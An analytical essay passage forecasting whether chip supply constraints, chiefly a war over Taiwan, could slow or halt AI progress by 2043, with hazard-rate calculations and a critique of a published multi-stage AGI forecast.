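If each lab had to discover its own methods, a lab with a tenth of the leader's physical compute would also have models about two years behind the leader's. If it could use the leader's methods as soon as they appeared, the lag would be about one year, because the leader's effective compute grows about tenfold a year when physical compute triples and efficiency improves 3.5-fold, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate. A lag of several months therefore suggests that something else is helping the lab catch up, or that the gap in usable compute is less than tenfold.

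Better efficiency is one explanation. A lab with few chips has more reason to look for methods that work well at small scale than a lab whose compute triples every year. Chinese companies have published many such methods, and American labs can read about them too. However, the Chinese models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, were not at the frontier for choosing experiments when they came out.

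A developer short of chips can also copy others' work. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, called distillation, lets the developer skip much of the experimentation that the stronger model needed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese labs of distilling their models. Published research, and simply knowing that an approach works, also save a follower many failed experiments. But copying has not made experiments unnecessary. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies still use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs.

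Chinese companies also use chips outside China, for example by renting them in Southeast Asian data centers, so counts of chips inside the country understate what their labs can use. American export controls limit this access but have not ended it.

No public data shows how much efficiency, access to chips abroad, and copying better-supplied labs each help keep China's AI lag short. Only efficiency would help in a worldwide shortage, when there would be no spare chips abroad and no better-supplied lab to copy. The short lag is good evidence that a shortage in one country delays that country only slightly, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a worldwide shortage.

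Changes in the lag between Chinese and American labs would be better evidence of how much progress depends on compute than the size of the lag. If progress is proportional to compute, a lab with a constant fraction of the leader's compute should stay a constant distance behind, and a lab whose compute grows more slowly should fall further behind every year. If Chinese compute grew at half the American rate for three years and the lag stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against proportionality, unless copying had also become easier.

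### From a slowdown to a halt

Even if AI progress depends only on compute, a chip shortage could slow it without coming close to stopping it. If the stock of AI compute grew by 50 percent a year, well below the slowdown threshold, the figures used by Whitfill and colleagues imply that AI could complete tasks about six times as long after five years. That would almost certainly count as a material improvement.

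Progress would continue for a while even if compute stopped growing, because labs could keep running experiments on their existing chips. For simplicity, let λ and β both equal 1, close to the estimated ratio of 0.95, and suppose that efficiency had been tripling every year. With experimental compute fixed, efficiency then rises by the same amount each year, about 1.1 times its starting level. After five years it is

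1 + 5 × 1.1 = 6.5

times as high, compared with 243 times if it had kept tripling. Task length would grow about 2.3-fold. That is very slow by recent standards, but new systems would probably still solve some tasks that the old ones could not.

A halt is more plausible if new methods only work with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found algorithmic efficiency improving about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They describe an extreme case with the formula

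capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the lab gets more chips, so fixed compute eventually means fixed capability. They also point out why the historical pattern may mislead. Labs looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If they faced a lasting shortage, they would look for methods that suit the chips they had.

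Software probably still has a lot of room to improve. Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute about a trillionfold before reaching physical limits. The estimate starts from the roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime, about 100,000 times fewer than the 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP Forethought assumed for a future AI model. Forethought then multiplies that gap by 10,000 to 10 billion to account for better data and learning methods than the brain's. The estimate is very rough, but even if it is a billion times too high, software could still improve 1,000-fold. A shortage of training data could stop progress sooner, though Forethought argues that software progress includes learning to do more with less data.

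A chip shortage would halt AI development only if compute almost completely stopped growing for about five years and neither people nor AI found enough improvements that work on existing chips. Ordinary production limits are unlikely to cause the first condition, and the progress of AI research in 2026 makes the second less likely than it used to be. If a slowdown comes from factories expanding too slowly, a reasonable estimate of the chance that it becomes a halt is a few percent. The chance is higher if a disaster stops chip production altogether, because the stock of working chips would then shrink.

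## War over Taiwan and other shocks to supply

A war over Taiwan is the disaster most likely to disrupt chip supply, because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips there. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. A forecaster can extend the trend in factory capacity, which grows a little every year, but a war either starts or doesn't, so the useful estimate is the probability that one starts in a given year.

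### How a yearly risk adds up

A war can begin on any day, so forecasters usually work with a continuous version of the hazard rate instead of counting whole years:

P = 1 − exp(−λT)

Here λ is the hazard rate per year, T is the number of years, and exp(−λT) is the chance of getting through all of them without a war. Rearranging the formula turns any published forecast into a yearly rate:

λ = −ln(1 − P) / T

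McGuire and Ottinger, in *Formosa*, put the chance of a Chinese invasion within ten years at 25 percent. The estimate is McGuire's, who came fourth out of 3,909 people in a forecasting contest on the war in Ukraine but claims no expertise on Taiwan. It implies a rate of about 2.9 percent a year. If that rate stays constant, the chance over twenty years is

1 − exp(−0.0288 × 20) ≈ 44%

The chance of an invasion over twenty years is less than 50 percent because the second decade adds risk only if the first passes without one. A slowdown counts only if it begins by the end of 2043, and the chance of an invasion in the 17 years until then is 39 percent.

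The rate may not be constant, even if nothing in the world changes. Suppose there is an even chance that China's leaders are determined to use force eventually, which makes the rate 6 percent a year, and an even chance that they are not, which makes it 0.5 percent. The ten-year probabilities are 45 and 5 percent, which average 25 percent. The twenty-year probabilities are 70 and 10 percent, which average 40 percent. A constant rate that gave 25 percent over ten years would give 44 percent over twenty. The average is lower because ten peaceful years would be evidence that the leaders were never determined to use force, which would reduce the estimated risk for the second decade.

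Politics also changes the risk of invasion. American officials think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They say an anti-corruption campaign has delayed China's military preparations, and that Beijing wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election brings in a friendlier government. If the ruling party wins a fourth term instead, they expect China to increasingly consider using force, and one official said this would make 2028 more dangerous.

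ICDS, an Estonian research center, expects the calm to last slightly longer. Its *Where There Is No Will, There Is No Way* (2026) points out that purges have left only two members on the Chinese commission that would have to order an attack, and that the armed forces have not yet adopted the joint training that a blockade or a landing requires. It adds that China went to war in Korea in 1950 and with India in 1962 despite being badly prepared, so a lack of readiness lowers the rate of war but not to zero.

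The risk could rise again later. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, found that China's leaders have no fixed timeline for unification and no current plan to invade in 2027 (ODNI 2026). But they publicly insist that unification is necessary for the "national rejuvenation" they aim to complete by 2049, three years after this forecast ends.

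### Current forecasts of an invasion or a blockade

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* and Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) publish probabilities that combine volunteers' forecasts. By November 2025, 886 people had answered the invasion question. Fewer people have answered Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan before the following years?* (2023).

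Traders bet real money in Polymarket's *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?* and in the invasion market that Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* tracks. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* uses play money. The defense intelligence company Janes relies on its own analysts.

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Probability | Implied rate per year |
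|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | November 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island within six months | 1% | 2% |
| McGuire and Ottinger | Undated | Invasion within ten years | 25% | 3% |
| Metaculus | July 2025 | Full-scale invasion before 2035 | 41% | 6% |
| Janes | Undated | Invasion within 6 to 12 months | 7% | at least 7% |
| Orrery | July 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 13% | 10% |
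| Manifold | May 2026 | Full-scale invasion before 2030 | 32% | 11% |
| Polymarket | June 2026 | Blockade by the end of 2026 that stops commercial traffic for at least 24 hours | 7% | 13% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale blockade before 2035 | 70% | 13% |

The implied rates range from 2 to 13 percent. Some of the gap between blockades and invasions comes from how they are defined, since stopping ships for a day is much easier than landing an army. Smaller events have higher probabilities, and treating those as the probability of war would overestimate it several times over. In March 2026, forecasters at Good Judgment Open (2026) gave a 23 percent chance that Taiwan would accuse China before 2027 of landing military personnel on the Pratas Islands, a remote outpost. Experts surveyed by CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, gave a cross-strait crisis at least a 50 percent chance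 in 2026.

RAND's question covers the most events, so definitions cannot explain why its figure is the lowest. Money and incentives probably matter more. A trader who bets against an invasion in the market Orrery tracks pays 87 cents to collect a dollar at the end of 2027. If traders want a 5 percent annual return for tying up their money, a price of 13 cents for an invasion corresponds to a probability of about 7 percent. This adjustment lowers the implied rate of invasion from 10 to 5 percent a year, close to Metaculus's rate. Manifold's traders also wait years for their winnings, which are in play money.

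Forecasts on Metaculus have also changed over time. The estimated chance of a full-scale invasion before 2028 fell from 20 percent in July 2025 to 10 percent in November. If the monthly risk had stayed constant, the shorter time remaining would have lowered the forecast only to 17 percent. The estimated chance of a blockade before 2035 rose from 60 percent in March to 70 percent in November.

The highest published figure is the share of experts who expect an attack, not the probability of one. According to TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036*, 70 percent of nearly 450 experts believed China would try to take Taiwan by force within about ten years. The survey, presented in full in Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), includes in that share both experts who are certain and those only slightly inclined to expect an attack. In an earlier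 edition, Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2033*, 70 percent also agreed, but only 12 percent agreed strongly. If the experts who expect an attack think it 55 percent likely and the others 20 percent, the average is about 45 percent.

Official statements can seem to conflict because some describe China's ability and others its intentions. Defense News (2026) reports both the Pentagon's view that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027 and ODNI's finding that China did not plan to start one that year. Liu (2026) argues in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that the "2027" countdown has led many observers to overstate the risk.

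Earlier warnings support Liu's point, since no invasion followed. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* cites an American admiral who said in 2022 that the window for an invasion could open that year or the next. A former national security adviser warned in 2021 that an invasion could come within two years, and repeated the two-year warning in 2023.

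The historical record gives a lower starting estimate than most of the forecasts. China did not invade Taiwan's main island in any of the 77 years from 1950 to 2026. A common rule for events that have never happened adds one imaginary occurrence and two imaginary years, which makes the annual probability of an invasion 1/79, or about 1.3 percent. That is probably too low for the coming decades, because China lacked a navy capable of an invasion for most of those years.

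A reasonable forecast for an invasion is therefore 1 percent in 2027, 3 percent a year from 2028 to 2035, and 2 percent a year from 2036 to 2043. The higher rate reflects the 2028 election and a better-prepared military. The later reduction allows for what eight more quiet years would reveal about China's intentions, while the 2049 goal is a reason not to go lower. When the rate varies, the yearly rates replace λT in the formula. They add up to 0.41, so

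P = 1 − exp(−0.41) ≈ 34%

That is close to the 30 percent that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for war to derail AI.

### Whether the fabs would stop

An invasion would almost certainly stop Taiwan's fabs, even if nobody bombed them. They need constant power, imported chemicals and spare parts, and visits from foreign engineers. ASML and TSMC can reportedly also disable the EUV machines remotely. ODNI notes that Chinese officials see a high risk that a landing would fail, but a failed landing would stop production too. A reasonable estimate is an 85 percent chance that an invasion would stop most production for at least a year.

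The effect of a blockade depends on how long it lasts. Gas generates nearly half of Taiwan's electricity, and the island stores only about two weeks' supply, so a blockade of a month or two could shut down the fabs even if no shots were fired. A 24-hour blockade would count as a blockade on Polymarket, but it would hardly affect the supply of chips, which take about four months to make. The 13 percent yearly rate for blockades is therefore no use for forecasting chip supply. A rate of about 1 percent a year seems more reasonable for a blockade that lasts for months and does not turn into an invasion.

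American involvement could spread the damage. McGuire and Ottinger cite a Metaculus forecast of a 62 percent chance that the United States would intervene, though McGuire's own estimate is 50 percent. If it did, American bases in Japan and South Korea could become targets, and those countries make most of the world's HBM and many of the chemicals that fabs use.

### How much capacity exists elsewhere

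For the next few years, factories outside Taiwan could replace only a small part of the loss. TSMC's first Arizona fab began making 4-nanometer chips in early 2025, including some for Nvidia. But *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) pointed out that those chips would have to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging until Arizona could do it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

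The share should then rise. TSMC has said that about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips will be in Arizona once it completes its plans there, and it has since added to those plans. It also intends to make 3-nanometer chips in Kumamoto, Japan. Samsung makes advanced logic chips in South Korea and is preparing a fab in Texas, and Intel has its own advanced process in Arizona. Samsung and Intel could not quickly take over TSMC's orders, because chip designers adapt each design to one manufacturer's process, and moving it to another takes a year or more.

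AI companies would have one advantage, which is that they could outbid phone and computer makers for the wafers that remained. The share of their supply that survives is:

supply left = capacity outside Taiwan × AI's share after the war / AI's share before the war

The table shows this calculation for two dates. Its first three rows are assumptions. The growth figures also depend on the assumptions that the stock of AI compute would otherwise have grown 2.2-fold a year around 2028 and 1.8-fold a year around 2040, and that output elsewhere rises 1.5-fold a year after the initial loss.

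| | War in 2028 | War in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafer capacity outside Taiwan | 15% | 50% |
| AI's share of wafers before the war | 40% | 60% |
| AI's share of the remaining wafers | 67% | 80% |
| AI chip supply left in the first year | 25% | 67% |
| Three-year growth in AI compute without a war | 10.6-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Three-year growth in AI compute with a war | 1.6-fold | 2.4-fold |

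Whether the war starts in 2028 or 2040, compute grows far less than the 5.2-fold needed to avoid a slowdown. Three years after a war in 2028, developers would have less than a sixth of the compute they would otherwise have had. Three years after a war in 2040, they would have about 40 percent, because the fabs would be more dispersed by then. But if growth is already slow by 2040, even a moderate loss would push it below the threshold.

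The location of fabs could also affect whether a war happens. American export controls have cut China off from Taiwan's best chips, so China has less to lose by stopping their production. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that if Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, they might see an attack as a way to slow the United States down, and that this incentive is strongest before the fabs disperse. They also say that politics will matter far more to Beijing than chips. Their argument is a reason to put slightly more of the risk before the mid-2030s, when a war would do the most damage to chip supply.

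### How long recovery would take

Published guesses about how long the disruption would last vary widely. The shortest is 20 months, for rival chipmakers to catch up with TSMC. The longest is about 15 years, with production at the level of the early 2000s, but it dates from 2022, before advanced chip production began in Arizona. A new fab usually takes three to five years, which suggests a duration between the two.

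ASML could replace the lost EUV machines faster than builders could replace the fabs. The world should have roughly 430 of these machines by the start of 2028. If half were in Taiwan, ASML could replace them in about two years at the 110 a year it hopes to be making by then, provided its own suppliers could still deliver. But the machines would need finished clean rooms, and many of the engineers who know how to run TSMC's processes would be in a war zone or under Chinese control. For a war in 2028, a reasonable estimate is that supply would take three to six years to return to its earlier level. By 2040, with large and experienced workforces elsewhere, it might take only one to three.

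Recovery could be much faster if a blockade ended with the fabs intact. The fabs would lose the wafers in production, up to four months of output, and would need more time to clean and test their equipment. Even so, a complete stop of one year would be enough to cause a slowdown if compute was otherwise growing 2.2-fold a year, because two years of normal growth would multiply compute by only 4.8.

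### What a war would do to demand

A war over Taiwan counts toward this probability only if chip supply is the binding constraint on AI development, but a war would also reduce how many chips companies could afford. ODNI expects investors across markets to be fearful even if the United States stays out, and says a long war involving the United States could bring unprecedented economic costs. AI developers depend heavily on borrowed money, so many of them would have to cut their chip orders.

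On the assumptions in the table, orders in 2028 would have to fall by about three-quarters before chips stopped being scarce. That is hard to imagine, particularly since governments would want more chips for their armed forces. In 2040 a fall of one-third would be enough, and a severe financial crisis could easily cause that. Given that the fabs stop for at least a year, the chance of a slowdown caused by chips is perhaps 90 percent for a war in 2028 and 60 percent for one in 2040. With the 85 percent chance that an invasion stops the fabs, this gives:

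2028: 0.85 × 90% ≈ 77%

2040: 0.85 × 60% = 51%

The figures for a long blockade should be lower, because the two sides could end it before the fabs had been shut for a year. If a blockade has a 40 percent chance of shutting the fabs for that long, it has a 36 percent chance of causing a slowdown in 2028 and a 24 percent chance in 2040.

### What the existing chips would still allow

A halt is much less likely than a slowdown because data centers outside Taiwan would keep running. If the stock of AI compute reaches 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and grows 2.2-fold in 2027, developers would enter 2028 with nearly six times as much compute as they had at the end of 2025. They could also move chips from serving customers to research.

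How long the existing chips last then matters. If no new ones arrived for five years and 10 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, 59 percent would still work at the end. Under the simple model in which algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, efficiency would rise about 5.3-fold, so effective compute would roughly triple. AI could then complete tasks about 1.7 times as long, so progress would be slow but probably wouldn't stop.

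If 30 percent of the chips went out of use every year, only 17 percent would remain after five years. Effective compute would fall by about 40 percent, and AI development could well halt. That is the rate in GATE, but it includes working chips that owners retire because better ones are available, which they would not do in a severe shortage. A total stop of five years is also much worse than the expected result of a war over Taiwan alone. If a war causes a slowdown, a chance of about 10 percent that it becomes a halt seems reasonable for a war in 2028, and about 3 percent for a war in 2040.

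### Helium, earthquakes and export controls

In 2026 chipmakers lost a major source of helium, which fabs use to cool wafers and find leaks, without losing much production. Qatar had been producing about a third of the world's supply when the war with Iran cut off exports from the Gulf. TSMC's advanced lines stayed full, and shipments of AI chips kept growing. Helium is a tiny part of a chip's cost, so chipmakers can outbid almost every other buyer, and they can recycle some of what they use. This is weak evidence of how they would cope with losing an input that has only one producer.

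Earthquakes strike Taiwan often, but so far they have stopped its fabs only briefly. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, the island's strongest in 25 years, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its equipment running again within ten hours, and none of its EUV machines were damaged. An earthquake in January 2025 cost the company about NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million), mostly in ruined wafers. An earthquake would have to be far more destructive to cause a year-long shortage, let alone a slowdown. If one that bad had a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, it would add less than 2 percentage points to the total probability over 17 years.

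American export controls mostly change who gets chips, so Chinese export controls on materials are more dangerous to world output. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe China's 2025 restrictions on exports of rare-earth metals and magnets, which showed that it was willing to use this kind of pressure. They expect its leverage to shrink over time. ODNI expects China to keep the United States dependent on its critical minerals but also to seek a stable economic relationship. A complete cutoff of a material such as gallium could stop some production within months, once stocks ran out. Other countries could probably build enough refining capacity within a few years, so a cutoff is more likely to cause a shortage than a slowdown.

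The rates of independent shocks add up. If an invasion has a rate of 3 percent a year and a serious cutoff of Chinese materials has a rate of 1 percent, the combined rate is 4 percent. But China would almost certainly stop exporting these materials during a war with the United States. If half of all cutoffs would come with an invasion, the combined rate is only 3.5 percent, but the war does more damage because fabs in Arizona and Japan would be short of materials when the world most needed their chips. A war in the Gulf could also disrupt two supplies at once, since Qatar provides Taiwan with both natural gas and helium. A forecaster can safely treat only earthquakes as independent of the other shocks discussed here.

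## A published chain of conditional probabilities examined

How a forecaster combines estimates for factory growth, demand and war can change the answer as much as the estimates themselves. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is one of the few published twenty-year forecasts that combine such estimates and include an explicit term for chips. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI who had advised chip companies, wrote it for a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. They put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4 percent.

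Part of the reason is that the target is demanding. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call AGI transformative only if it can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour per human equivalent. An AI that outperformed every scientist but cost $1,000 an hour would not count. They expected stunning advances in AI by 2043 that would still fall short of this.

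### Ten factors and their product

The method rests on a rule that holds for any events, whether or not they affect each other:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each of the ten estimates therefore assumes that everything above it in the table has already gone right.

| Factor | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
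| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and make them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail AI | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not | 95% | 0.40% |

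It would be a mistake to read the fifth line as a 54 percent chance that chips or power limit AI. The estimate applies only to worlds in which the first four steps succeed, and they all succeed in just 2.3 percent of cases. The chance that the chain gets that far and then breaks at chips and power is

2.3% × 54% ≈ 1.2%

In the other 97.7 percent of cases, at least one earlier condition has already failed, and the chain doesn't estimate whether chips were also short. The fifth factor also explains little of the low total, which would rise only from 0.4 to about 0.9 percent if chips and power were certain to be plentiful.

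### How they reach 46 percent for chips and power

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the world would need between 300,000 and 1 billion wafers. The range is wide because nobody knew how much compute it would take to do a person's work. At the rate factories worldwide made advanced logic wafers for 2025's chips, 300,000 wafers would take about a month to make and 1 billion would take about 300 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of success across the range of possible needs and averaged the results.

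Time is the main difficulty at the upper end, because the whole supply chain would have to grow before it could fill an order that large. The deadline is 2043, so if the industry learned only in 2039 how many chips it needed, it would have time for about one round of construction.

The 46 percent already includes substantial help from AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that a world close to transformative AGI will build fabs and power plants far faster than the world of 2023 did, and they say their forecast would be much lower without this condition. But they exclude any help from the finished AI in building the chips needed to create it. In the discussion of the paper, Sanders gave 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>35</sup> operations as a possible range for training an early AGI, and only weaker or more expensive forerunners could help make the chips for that training.

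They put the chance of enough wafers at 51 percent and the chance of enough power at 57 percent. If the two were independent, the chance of having both would be 29 percent. They arrive at 46 percent because both depend on how much compute AI turns out to need, and a low requirement makes both easy to meet. An invented example with two equally likely cases gives almost the same figures:

| | Enough wafers | Enough power | Both |
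|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs little compute | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| AI needs a great deal | 7% | 19% | 1% |
| Average | 51% | 57% | 46% |

Within each case the two are independent. They are linked only because the forecaster does not know which case is true.

Wafers fall short in 49 percent of cases, power in 43 percent, and at least one of them in 54 percent. Both therefore fall short in 49 + 43 − 54 = 38 percent of cases, leaving 11 percent in which only wafers do and 5 percent in which only power does. A forecaster asking whether chips limit AI can count the 11 percent, but has to decide which shortage would limit AI first in the 38 percent where both occur.

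### How they reach 70 percent for war

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war at 40 percent and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past 2043 at 75 percent:

1 − 0.40 × 0.75 = 70%

Their main example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which they expect would drastically cut TSMC's output for AI for many years. The 34 percent chance of an invasion estimated earlier should be compared with the 40 percent rather than the resulting 30 percent, which leaves out wars that would not cause a decisive delay.

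One reader objected that Samsung was only about one generation of technology behind TSMC, that Intel was about two behind, and that Nvidia had recently been using Samsung. Sanders replied that AI could manage without TSMC, but only after several years. Nvidia would have to adapt its designs, bid for capacity that Samsung had promised to other customers, and then solve the early production problems. In a boom, Nvidia might already be using most of Samsung's capacity, so it would have nowhere to move production. Sanders thought that if transformative AGI was likely to come only in the five or ten years before the 2043 deadline, a delay of a few years might have an even chance of pushing it past that date.

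That reasoning makes the 75 percent a poor guide to the chance of a slowdown. A war in 2028 that held back compute for three years would count as a slowdown even if AI development recovered long before 2043.

Another reader argued that a war could also speed up AI development, presumably because governments would spend more on it, and put the chance at about 20 percent. The reader thought a war before 2030 was more likely to have this effect, and that a war in 2041 almost certainly wouldn't. The chain has a separate factor for war slowing AI development but none for war speeding it up. The earlier estimates could include the speedup, but a forecaster who lists only things that can go wrong will easily forget to raise those estimates to account for it.

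### Parallel paths and incomplete conditions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that almost any method that multiplies ten probabilities will give low odds. They say such a method can be unfair if it leaves out other paths to the goal or uses probabilities that are not truly conditional on the earlier steps, and that theirs avoids both problems.

In the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a critic illustrated the problem of missing paths with the sum of five random quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The sum is above its average half the time, because a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another. A forecaster who requires all five to be above average gets

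(1/2)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 3%

AI has similar trade-offs. For example, better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and a more capable AI can work with worse robots. Sanders replied that their method multiplies conditional probabilities, while the critic's example does not. That answers only half of the objection, because conditional probabilities give the right chance that all five quantities are above average, but the goal can be reached without all five being above average.

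The objection is weaker against the chip factor than against the rest of the chain, because averaging over possible compute needs already accounts for the possibility that good algorithms make up for scarce wafers. It applies more to the second factor, on learning speed. The critic pointed out that developers can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI at once and combine what they learn. Sanders agreed for tasks that a computer can simulate, but expected slow real-world feedback to hold AI back elsewhere, as it had with self-driving cars. The critic also withdrew part of the complaint, because the paper does consider algorithms far more efficient than the brain.

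The debate about conditions centered on the world shortly before transformative AGI arrives. The paper assumes a 0.5 percent chance of a severe depression each year, or about 10 percent over twenty years, and that about half of such depressions would cause a decisive delay. A reader replied that a world in which AI already did a fifth of all work should be much less prone to depression than the historical record suggests, and should find it much easier to build fabs. Sanders agreed that AI would speed things up, but doubted that the gains would be early or large enough. If AI did half the work at OpenAI, its roughly 400 employees could do the work of 800, which Sanders called great but not "path-breaking", because they would still be short of chips for experiments.

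Sanders thought the biggest disagreement was about how quickly AI would improve itself. The ten factors stay fairly separate, as the paper treats them, if AI improves itself slowly, but if it does so quickly, success on the first few makes most of the others much more likely.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several readers suspected the paper of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy: making an event look unlikely by listing many stages it has to pass and giving each a moderate probability. Yudkowsky's main example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, which gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. As *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Silver listed six stages, from the "free-for-all" of the early campaign to the "endgame", and gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance of passing each one:

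0.5<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.6%

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. A 50 percent chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25 percent chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent, and he won.

Multiplying was not the mistake. The trouble was that each stage Trump passed was evidence about what kind of candidate he was, so the later probabilities should have been higher. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that Trump's support was solid, so that he would pass each stage with a probability of 90 percent, and an 80 percent chance that it was weak, so that he would pass each with a probability of 40 percent. The chance of passing the first stage is then 50 percent, just as Silver had it. But the chance of passing all six is

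0.2 × 0.9<sup>6</sup> + 0.8 × 0.4<sup>6</sup> ≈ 11%

That is seven times Silver's figure. After four successes, the probability of solid support would be 86 percent, and the chance of passing the last two stages would be 72 percent, close to the market's estimate. These numbers are invented, but they show how a forecaster can judge each stage reasonably in isolation and still be badly wrong about the total.

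Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends estimating a probability in stages. Kaufman had used this method to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work, and Yudkowsky had criticized the result. Kaufman says he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would justify signing up, so he did not add stages to push the number down. He also argues that working through stages makes people think about steps they would otherwise forget, and that Yudkowsky's two examples of failure are too few to show that the method usually does worse than a hunch. One of those examples is Kaufman's own estimate, which nobody can check yet.

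Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also have a fair defense. They put the probability of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41 percent. Ten factors would have to average about 91 percent to give that result, while the factors for 2043 average about 58 percent. Ten factors can therefore give a moderate answer, but only if the forecaster puts most of them above 90 percent.

### The assumptions of 2023 three years later

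By late 2026, the paper's assumptions about how quickly companies could find money and chips looked too pessimistic. In the 2023 discussion, Sanders doubted that Nvidia could outbid Apple for scarce chip capacity, and imagined that companies might be building fabs "left and right" for AI in 2035. Three years after the discussion, chipmakers were already doing so, and Nvidia looked likely to take most of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers by 2027. The big American designers used about 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025, more than the low end of the paper's requirement, though that requirement was for much more efficient chips.

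The assumption about chip efficiency has held up better. A reader described the paper's hypothetical future chip as 100 times more cost-effective than an H100 and noted that this was close to the existing trend. A hundredfold improvement over twenty years requires about a 1.26-fold improvement each year, and Epoch AI estimates that past improvement was 1.3-fold a year.

The paper's estimate of the cost of running AI has probably aged worst. The critic read the paper as saying that a human brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. Matching even the lower figure would take 50,000 H100s running at their theoretical speed, which would cost about $137,000 an hour at October 2026 rents. Customers pay far less than that for AI that can complete software tasks of many hours. Software is only part of human work, and some jobs may need far more compute, but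 the gap is still too large to ignore. Sanders said in 2023 that lowering the estimate 10- to 100-fold would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the third factor, which would raise the total to between 0.65 and 0.9 percent.

AI's effect on research has come close to Sanders's thought experiment about OpenAI. Sanders imagined a doubling of output, and the estimate discussed earlier is that AI alone speeds up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold in 2026. The best evidence that still supports the paper concerns physical work. Sanders pointed out that many people would gladly operate robots remotely for very little pay, yet hardly anyone employs them to do it. This suggests that robots' hardware is a problem as well as their software.

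Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own estimates and predicted that they would find it hard to get above 10 percent. Suppose a reader in late 2026 raises the first three factors to 90, 70 and 40 percent, which brings the total to 2.6 percent. Better AI should also help with designing robots and building fabs, so the reader raises those factors to 80 and 75 percent, and the total rises to 5.7 percent. If AI arrives earlier, wars and depressions also have less time to interfere and there is more time to recover from them, as Sanders acknowledged. Raising the product of the last five factors from the paper's 38 percent to 68 percent brings the total to just over 10 percent. These substitutes are only illustrative, but most of the increase beyond 2.6 percent comes from adjusting later factors to reflect the first three changes.

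### Long chains and long lists

Success in the paper requires every stage to go right, but a chip-limited slowdown can happen in several ways, such as slow growth in factory output, a war, or a slump in investment that leaves too few fabs. Adding up the probabilities of these routes can create the opposite problem. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating each item on a long list makes the total much too high. It adds that people seldom write out the sum, and instead just say that something could happen in many ways, leaving the listener to overestimate its probability.

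The table compares the two errors for an event whose true probability is 20 percent. In the middle column, the event requires every stage to occur, and the forecaster underestimates each stage's probability by 3 percentage points. In the last column, the event can happen by any of several mutually exclusive routes, and the forecaster overestimates each route's probability by 3 points.

| Number of stages or routes | Estimate if every stage is required | Estimate if any route is enough |
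|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 23% |
| 5 | 16% | 35% |
| 10 | 14% | 50% |
| 20 | 10% | 80% |

Small errors distort the list of routes more than the chain of stages because each route is less likely than each stage. A 3-point error hardly matters when each of ten stages has a true probability of about 85 percent, but it more than doubles the estimate for a route whose true probability is 2 percent. Such errors are easy to make because few people can feel the difference between 2 and 5 percent. In a long chain, failing to condition each probability on the earlier stages usually distorts the result more than errors of a few points do, as the Trump example shows.

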